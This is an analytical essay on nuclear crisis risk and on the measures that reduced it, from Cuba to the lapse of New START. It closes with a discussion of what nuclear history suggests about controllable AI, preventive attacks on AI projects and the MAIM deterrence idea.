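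The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks such accounts leave out luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in our control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and that it matters more now that the last senior participant in the Cuban crisis has died. His main example is France, where he finds some sources of this overconfidence particularly acute. He also co-wrote Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), whose cases include Cuba, the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, Able Archer and Kargil. It concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

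The two camps are largely arguing about the same events, but they disagree about what one person's good decision proves. If almost any officer in Petrov's position would have reported a false alarm, his caution was a safeguard that we can expect to work again. If half would have reported an attack, the world was lucky that he was on duty.

Petrov's case somewhat supports Tertrais, because any trained officer could have had the same reasons to doubt the warning, while B-59 gives some support to Pelopidas, since Arkhipov could have been on any of the four submarines. But nobody can test what a different crew would have done on either night. There is also no agreed definition of a near miss, and Chatham House (2022) acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about which incidents were close.

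Pelopidas's warning about overconfidence holds even if luck played only a small part. A leader who comes through a crisis will probably conclude that his method works, but a method that fails one time in four would usually have brought him through too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) lists four biases that affect leaders' decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is unwarranted faith in a judgement because the evidence seems to make a coherent story.

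### What zero nuclear uses can show

Suppose there have been 20 nuclear crises, all alike and independent of each other, each with the same chance *p* of nuclear use. The chance that all 20 end without it is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* for which this falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A risk above about 14 per cent per crisis would therefore make the actual record quite surprising. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. Much lower risks fit the record better, but the record gives little basis for choosing among them.

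| Risk of nuclear use per crisis | Chance of 20 crises without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 14% | 5% |
| 33% | 0.03% |

The figure of 20 comes from the best-known dataset on nuclear crises, which Kroenig (2013) used in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* to study which side wins. He divided the 20 crises into 52 "dyads", each pairing one state with one opponent. Treating the dyads as separate trials would lower the ceiling to about 6 per cent, but that would be a mistake because one confrontation can supply several dyads. Using all 512 crises in the International Crisis Behavior data would lower it to 0.6 per cent, but that would be a worse mistake because most of these crises did not have nuclear weapons on both sides. Counting only Cuba, Able Archer and Kargil raises the ceiling to 63 per cent.

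The dataset is small even for its original purpose. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed it in *Survivability, Not Superiority* and urged caution about any strong conclusion, because the results depend on the statistical model. They were studying victories and had at least some to compare, whereas no crisis has ever led to nuclear use.

### Why the crises cannot simply be pooled

The calculation wrongly assumes that the crises were alike. Bell and Macdonald point out that the usual lists put the Berlin crises alongside the war in Angola and a 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, in Cuba. Suppose that 19 of the 20 crises each carried a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear use and the Cuban missile crisis carried a risk of one in three. The chance of getting through all 20 without nuclear use would still be about 65 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore does not refute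 the view that the Cuban missile crisis came very close to causing one.

The crises weren't independent either. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already confronted each other over Berlin before the Cuban crisis, and later leaders knew how both crises had ended. If the 20 crises contain only as much information as five independent ones, the ceiling rises from 14 to 45 per cent. The restraint of earlier leaders may also be a poor guide to how newer ones will behave. McDermott notes that many leaders of newer nuclear states head personal regimes, in which institutions and public opinion constrain them less.

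Leaders also choose which crises to enter. They will usually stay out of a confrontation that they expect to end in disaster, so the most dangerous crises may never have begun. Avoiding such crises does provide safety, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if a leader misjudged the danger and entered one.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If an all-out nuclear war had killed most of humanity, few people would be left to study the record, so those who do study it will tend to find that no such war happened. This bias is much weaker for limited nuclear use, such as a nuclear torpedo in the Atlantic or a single warhead in Kashmir, because many historians would have survived to record it.

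Secrecy affects what we know about near misses more than it affects the count of nuclear wars, since a government could hardly hide a nuclear explosion in a war. The short-range warheads in Cuba stayed secret for decades, so there may be other close calls known only to a few ministries. But the known cases may also look worse than they were. Participants remember dramatic moments and journalists repeat them, which is partly how Gordievsky's telegram came to be treated as evidence of a near-war.

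Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident that has never happened by working out how often each part fails and combining the figures. Martin Hellman favours applying this method to deterrence, but says it can't be transferred directly because a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary continuously in severity. Nobody can say how many crises like Kargil are equivalent to one like the Cuban missile crisis. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* goes further and argues that we do not really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. It adds that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite having millions of pages of documents.

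### Kennedy's odds

The most famous estimate comes from Kennedy himself, who put the odds in October 1962 at "between one out of three and even". Writers disagree about which event he meant. Saradzhyan presents the estimate as the odds of nuclear war. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) presents it as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, but then treats it as the risk of a nuclear exchange. The first of Stigler's descriptions is closer to the original, since Theodore Sorensen, the aide who reported the remark, wrote of the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war.

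An invasion of Cuba that both sides fought with conventional weapons would still have been a war with the Soviet Union. If such a war had an even chance of turning nuclear, Kennedy's figure implies a risk of nuclear use of about 17 to 25 per cent. If the chance was one in ten, the risk was about 3 to 5 per cent.

Kennedy had no method for arriving at his figure, and his behaviour makes it hard to believe that he meant nuclear war. If he had thought the blockade carried a one in three risk of nuclear war, he would have been risking many millions of lives to remove a few dozen missiles. He might have done so if he thought that giving way would only lead to a worse confrontation over Berlin, but more likely he was expressing how frightened he had been.

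Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the danger was much lower. The historians James Blight and David Welch, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), found that the "hawks" wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the "doves" wanted the one with the least risk of nuclear catastrophe. The hawks' confidence deserves little weight, because both groups had the same intelligence and neither knew about the nuclear torpedoes or took into account that Cuba's defenders had nuclear weapons.

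### What experts and forecasters estimate

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest expert survey on nuclear risk, covering 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Respondents spent a median of nine hours on two rounds of questions and explained their answers in writing.

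The table shows the survey's main results, along with earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Year and respondents | Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | — |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | — |
| 2022, 12 experts and 88 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
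| 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Same survey | Deliberate detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Same survey | Launch in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way, by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Same survey | Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the 1997 and 2005 questions were about any nuclear attack, while the 2022 question and the main 2024 question were about catastrophes. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the 2024 medians come to about 0.25 per cent a year for the experts and 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later version of the study, which gives the same medians and should not count as a second confirmation.

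Answers also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts answered between 1 and 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters between 0.15 and 2.3 per cent. A separate sample of 401 members of the public had a median of 10 per cent. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it comes mostly from questions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2045. The experts were volunteers, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

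Williams and colleagues also asked how much a detonation before 2030 would change the respondents' forecasts of a catastrophe. The median expert would quadruple the forecast after a deliberate detonation, triple it after a launch based on a mistake, and leave it unchanged after an accidental detonation. About 15 per cent of respondents would lower their forecast after an accident, because they thought it might frighten governments into reducing the danger. On this view, leaders' decisions matter far more to the risk of a large nuclear war than faulty warheads do.

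In three workshops held for the Carnegie Endowment study in 2024, 36 specialists and forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of each further step, such as a nuclear alert, a first nuclear explosion or an attack on an American state. "Nuclear use" included a test or demonstration outside a country's own territory, so it was a much broader category than nuclear war.

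For one of the China scenarios, the participants' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war were 20 orders of magnitude apart. Part of that gap means little, because one in 10 billion and one in a million billion both amount to "never". But the participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. For every scenario, they named at least five different routes to all-out war as the most likely, and on average each thought there was a 70 to 75 per cent chance that such a war would follow the route they had named. Their kind of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

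Governments act on such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. President Joe Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and his government began warning Moscow of the consequences. Russian troops withdrew from the city that November before Ukraine had encircled them, so there is no way to tell whether the estimate was accurate.

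### A range to carry forward

The 20 crises in Kroenig's list occurred about once every three years. If future crises come at the same rate and account for all deliberate and mistaken launches, the 2024 forecasts for 2030 imply that the risk of nuclear use per crisis is about 1 per cent for the median expert and 0.3 per cent for the median superforecaster. The forecasts varied widely, so a sensible range for an average nuclear crisis is 0.1 to 5 per cent. Any risk in that range is compatible with 20 crises and no nuclear use.

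For a crisis as severe as Cuba, the range should be higher and wider, perhaps from 1 to 25 per cent. The top assumes an even chance of war and an even chance that the war would have turned nuclear. The bottom assumes that Kennedy and Khrushchev would have kept looking for a compromise after another setback, and that their officers would have kept obeying orders.

Both ranges are for the first nuclear explosion. All-out nuclear war is less likely, but there is no agreement on how much less. In about two-thirds of the Carnegie Endowment assessments, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop after limited use than to end in attacks on American states.

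## What reduced the danger after each crisis?

Governments reduced the danger mainly by agreeing on communication channels, rules for their armed forces and, for some decades, limits on their weapons. Most of the channels and rules have lasted, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Better technology also helped and made some of the agreements possible.

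### The hotline

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link between Washington and Moscow to 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis, when Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, suggested it to officials in Washington. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but talks stalled until the crisis showed how dangerous slow messages could be. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It connected teletype machines because the planners feared that a telephone would encourage emotional outbursts and mistranslations. The equipment was ordinary, but before the crisis the governments had lacked the political will to install it.

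Leaders first used the line during the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which Moscow backed Egypt and Syria. They had not used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. Once the war began, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the two leaders used the line just as its planners had hoped. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed the news to Egypt.

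Two days later Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting in Syria. Johnson moved a fleet towards the Syrian coast but made no threat in reply, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, partly because it is faster than ordinary diplomacy. Moscow had told a KGB officer in Washington to find out informally how the Americans would react to Soviet intervention, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. Simon and Simon's criticism is fair, but Kosygin could have sent the same threat through an ambassador, and he would then have waited hours for a calming answer.

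*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) shows that later American leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did so during the India-Pakistan war of 1971, and Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Specialists have also long doubted that the line would survive a nuclear war, when leaders would need it to arrange a ceasefire. Still, by 2020 it had worked continuously for 57 years, with satellite links, fax and email added over that time.

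### Rules for tests and for ships

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout and showed that the rivals could reach an agreement. But they kept testing underground and building more weapons, and it is hard to name a later crisis that the treaty made less dangerous.

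The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 had a narrower purpose, and there is better evidence that it worked. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, it forbade the two navies to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other's ships. It also forbade them to shine searchlights at those ships, as American aircraft had done to the men on B-59's bridge. The Federation of American Scientists says each side would also normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés and meet the other every year to review how the agreement was working.

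*Trust Began with a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Some of that decline may reflect the better relations of the 1970s. The events of September 1983 are more convincing evidence that the agreement helped, because relations were terrible then. Soviet ships were harassing the American and Japanese crews searching for wreckage of a South Korean airliner. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and its Pacific commander recalled that the harassment stopped.

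The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* is more sceptical, arguing that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their own strategies, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. This view has some merit. The rules left out submarines operating against other submarines because the United States insisted on it, and the agreement did not stop American aircraft from making their mock bombing run over Zeleny in the spring of 1983. The agreement worked against reckless captains and pilots, but much less well against provocation that governments had ordered.

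### What changed Reagan's approach

In January 1984, ten months after he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan gave a televised speech urging dialogue with it. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of late 1983 had made Reagan fear an accidental nuclear war. Others, including his adviser Jack Matlock, thought he had always intended to negotiate once the United States had rebuilt its strength. Still others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985.

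Extracts from Reagan's diary, published by the National Security Archive (2013), support part of Fischer's case. On 16 November 1983, five days after Able Archer ended, he discussed setting up a direct channel to Soviet leaders outside the bureaucracy. In June 1984 he wrote of the Soviets that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face.

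But these entries do not mention Able Archer. The National Security Archive also suggests that Reagan reached his conclusion in June after weighing a "rather stunning array of indicators" from American intelligence, but that phrase comes from a memo that CIA director William Casey wrote five days after the diary entry. McFarlane said in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction to the exercise several times that November, but on another occasion he could not remember hearing about it.

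Casey's memo contained a good argument. Some Soviet measures, such as ending the army's help with the harvest, were expensive, and a government that is only posturing usually chooses something cheap. The next day, two of Casey's analysts urged him to tell colleagues that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger. Reagan was therefore more willing than many of his intelligence officials to believe that Soviet leaders were afraid. The events of 1983 probably hastened a change he was already inclined to make, but that change produced no major arms treaty until Gorbachev was in power.

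### Launch notices and the treaty of 1987

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use the hotline to warn each other of military activities, such as missile launches, that might be misunderstood. In 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, so that officials could exchange such information without involving their leaders. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before every launch of a long-range ballistic missile.

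Notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the radar crews were never told. They reported a possible attack, and before the alarm passed, President Boris Yeltsin had activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20 and the Pershing II. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. The treaty did not end Moscow's fear of a sudden attack, because submarines close to the Soviet coast could still launch missiles. But it was harder to reverse than a promise of restraint, because a government that changed its mind would have to build new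 missiles.

### India and Pakistan after Lahore

At Lahore in February 1999, India and Pakistan promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and to report nuclear accidents. These promises could not have prevented the Kargil war, which began with a deliberate attack. The hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations did not help much either. According to Sood, the Pakistani side used it to insist that the intruders were militants.

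The agreements were more useful in the next crisis. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan together mobilised nearly a million soldiers. They still exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities on 1 January 2002, as required by an older agreement not to attack those sites, and gave each other notice of missile tests in the following months. They signed a formal agreement on missile test notices in 2005 and another on nuclear accidents in 2007.

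The notices do not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed one into Pakistan and did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but relations were fairly quiet at the time.

After its first strikes in May 2025, India offered over the military hotline to stop, but Pakistan retaliated. The two countries' directors of military operations spoke again three days later, shortly before the ceasefire. In between, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned Pakistan's army chief and both countries' foreign ministers, so the hotline was not the only channel that mattered. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi has since ruled out talks with Pakistan, and Sood does not know whether that includes private contacts.

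### The American mediator

American mediation helped to end several of these crises. In June 2002 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, obtained a pledge from Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, to "permanently" stop militants crossing into Indian Kashmir. He took the pledge to Delhi and announced it at India's request. By late June, according to Sood, infiltration and firing across the Line of Control had fallen by 90 per cent. After Pakistan-based militants killed 174 people in Mumbai in November 2008, senior American officials visited both capitals within about a week. India did not retaliate militarily.

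The effects did not last, because mediators managed each crisis without settling the dispute over Kashmir. The United States helped in 2002 partly because it needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan border. Mediation may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. Sood, like the CIA's analysts in 1999, thinks Pakistan counts on outside powers to step in.

India and Pakistan have also ended a crisis without a mediator. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir, and Indian troops then raided sites across the Line of Control. The United States stayed out, and Pakistan said no raid had taken place, which spared it from having to respond.

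### Sharing the locks

Some technical remedies could help a rival only if the two governments trusted each other enough to share them. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described permissive action links, a type of lock for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar. Describing the basic idea revealed little about American warheads. Soviet engineers later built their own locks, though they might have done so without American encouragement because their leaders were so determined to control their officers.

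More advanced safety devices were harder to share. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared American efforts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his finding that complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and much trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Engineers can explain a coded lock's purpose in a speech, but to help fit one inside a warhead they may need to know how the warhead works.

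In 1999 Sechser wrote in Defense News that the United States had shared its nuclear safety technology only with its closest European allies, because it feared that helping other states would undermine the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He proposed declassifying early American devices for India and Pakistan to use, and argued that the treaty did not expressly forbid this. After 2001 the United States paid for security equipment and training in Pakistan but withheld the designs of its weapon locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

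Such cooperation has become harder with China too. Ten years after the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing, NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that their rivalry has derailed official work there. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of permissive action links to AI. It recommends building contacts between experts early, but warns that technical help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. Sharing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents might be safer.

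### Did technology calm the politics?

Technology, as well as diplomacy, reduced the danger. From the early 1960s, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors, and the first treaty limiting those launchers, in 1972, relied on such counts. Missile submarines gave both sides a secure means of retaliating after a nuclear attack. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. On this view, weapons technology gave the superpowers a shared interest, which then became the basis for a treaty negotiated by diplomats.

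Satellites and submarines made restraint more attractive, but governments could still frighten each other, so these technologies explain the treaties more persuasively than they explain the crises. Satellite photographs exposed the Soviet Union's shortage of missiles in 1961, and Khrushchev responded by sending missiles to Cuba. By 1983 the Soviet Union had dozens of missile submarines, but its leaders still feared a first strike, partly because of another technical advance, more accurate American missiles.

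### Which gains have lapsed?

The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. That left New START, a 2010 treaty limiting each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. NTI explains that Russia stopped carrying out the treaty's verification measures but promised to respect the limits. American officials later thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

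In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year without verification. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, and his officials called for wider talks including China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A week later, Isachenkov (2026) reported in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* that Moscow would observe the old limits as long as it saw Washington doing the same.

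Negotiations on a replacement have been slow to start. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that agreement does not limit any weapons.

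*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits treaties with the dramatic cuts in the U.S. and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War, though the end of the Cold War also made both the treaties and the cuts much easier. How much the cuts matter for future crises is debatable, because smaller stockpiles do more to limit the damage of a nuclear war than to prevent one from starting. The loss of inspections may be more dangerous than larger stockpiles would be, because each side now knows less about the other's forces and has more reason to assume the worst.

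Agreements that don't limit weapons have lasted better than those that do. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The Incidents at Sea agreement has also survived, though Russian attack aircraft flew very close to the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that a senior Russian official had since suggested updating the agreement.

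### Slower, weaker or easier to reverse?

Political measures were not always slower than engineering ones.

| Remedy | How long it took | How it could fail or end |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Ten months after the Cuban crisis | Leaders do not use it, or use it to make threats |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Four years after Able Archer, and over three more to destroy the missiles | One government withdraws, as the United States did in 2019 |
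| Coded locks for weapons in Europe | Nine months from Kennedy's order to top priority, and longer to install | A government releases the codes |
| Strong-link and weak-link warheads | More than 20 years to reach half the American arsenal | An accident defeats the design, or older warheads stay in service |

Political measures were usually weaker than technical ones in that they worked only if leaders chose to use them well. A warhead's strong link blocks stray current regardless of what leaders decide, but Johnson used the hotline to reassure and Kosygin used it to threaten. However, no technical device could have removed the Pershing II from West Germany or persuaded Musharraf to restrain militants.

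Weapons limits were also easier to reverse than most technical safeguards. A single government could end them, and did so when it decided the other was cheating or a better deal was available. Hotlines, launch notices and rules for ships lasted through much worse relations, probably because they placed little burden on either side and didn't require giving up any weapons.

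## Which routes to crisis would remain if AI obeyed its owners?

At least four routes to crisis would remain. A government could attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, or mistake the rival's ordinary work for a bid for dominance. A government could also use AI for a limited attack, trusting nuclear deterrence to keep the response limited too. AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find, which would frighten the states that own them. Controllable AI would remove part of the danger in each case, but it would also make a lead in AI more useful, so others would have more reason to fear it.

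### The "nuclear alignment" argument

AI researchers call a system aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper (2025) writes that the technical "nuclear alignment" problem is "virtually solved", because reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. He still expects the danger of nuclear war to last for the foreseeable future, for institutional reasons.

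With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Nuclear weapons almost always do what their owners intend.
2. Nuclear-armed states have still come into crises that could have ended in nuclear war.
3. So a weapon can be reliable and remain dangerous.
4. Advanced AI would give rival governments similar reasons to compete with, fear and threaten each other.
5. So AI that obeyed its owners would still leave a serious danger of war.

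The crises of 1962, 1983 and 1999 strongly support step 2. They support step 1 less well, because in October 1962 some Soviet officers could have fired nuclear weapons without permission. But the argument still works with a weaker first step, that much of the danger would have remained even if the weapons had been perfect. That was true of Cuba, and at Kargil nearly all the danger came from decisions by generals and ministers. None of the crises can support step 4, because it is a claim about AI.

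Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid approaches that failed. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to lock in the American lead. Nuclear history can suggest which dangers to look for in AI, but we can't use it in these ways to estimate how likely they are.

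Casper thinks alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the wider system in which people use AI, and if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. The paper lists five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment by itself eliminates only one, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. Malicious use, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to obedient AI systems would all remain possible.

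One reader told Casper that hardly any alignment researchers believe their work is sufficient, but that it is still necessary. Casper answered that existing methods are more likely than not good enough already. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, and the UK AI Security Institute's evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor counts against it. Nuclear history also gives a reason to value technical work, since coded locks would have made the Cuban crisis considerably safer.

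Another reader objected that most coordination problems are "things you can solve by being smarter", so today's institutional difficulties will not last long once AI is much more capable than people. This may be true of misunderstandings, but it is less convincing for commitment problems, because two governments can understand their situation perfectly and still be unable to make a binding promise. AI might help them check whether a promise is being kept, but they would first have to agree to the checks.

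### Harm without an accident or a villain

People who study AI risk often divide it into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation so that even sensible people make dangerous choices. Their example is Europe's railways in 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start and widen the First World War, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

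Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had behaved differently. This is largely true of Able Archer, because each side's precautions could look threatening to the other whoever was in command. It is less true of Cuba and Kargil, because a different Soviet leader might not have sent the missiles, and a different Pakistani army chief might not have sent troops across the Line of Control. Explanations of these crises therefore need to include structural risk without ignoring who made the decisions.

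Competition can also undermine safety measures that work. An Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched emergency braking off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Even if researchers discover how to make AI controllable, developers who fear falling behind may not always use those methods.

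### Attacking a rival before it pulls ahead

Fear of a rival's growing power is the usual motive for a preventive attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether AGI could create this fear. One contributor, Karl Mueller, writes that competition over AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. A government that expects a rival to become unstoppable has the same reason to attack whether or not it is right.

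Bombing a data centre might not eliminate a model, because the developers may have copies elsewhere. The air strike that Kennedy considered in 1962 had a similar weakness, since it would probably have missed a few missiles. Khrushchev could end that crisis by taking his missiles home, but a government that agreed to give up a trained model could secretly keep a copy, so such a settlement would be harder to trust.

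In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that fear of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a situation in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They could begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. If every government expected this response, none would bid for dominance.

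The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before the dangerous event, using its own estimate of what the rival is building and why.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, and they recall a saying associated with the Cuban crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Better algorithms and chips might also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving rivals without an obvious target. They still think MAIM could buy time, but they cannot say whether it or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

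Other critics would rather reduce the fear than exploit it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster, regardless of who is ahead or how fast AI develops. MAIM is quite convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do, but much less so as a way to keep them calm, because it gives each of them a standing reason to prepare attacks on the others.

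Controllable AI would weaken one of the two main motives for such an attack and strengthen the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that MAIM appeals to governments that fear a rival's AI will escape control, and to governments that fear the rival will use it to dominate them. If AI reliably obeyed its owners, the first group would have less to fear, but the second would have more, because the risk that powerful AI would turn on its owners now makes a decisive lead harder to use.

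Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a framework for judging when these fears would lead to war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms, but an attack more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This reverses the usual picture, in which the state falling behind attacks. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

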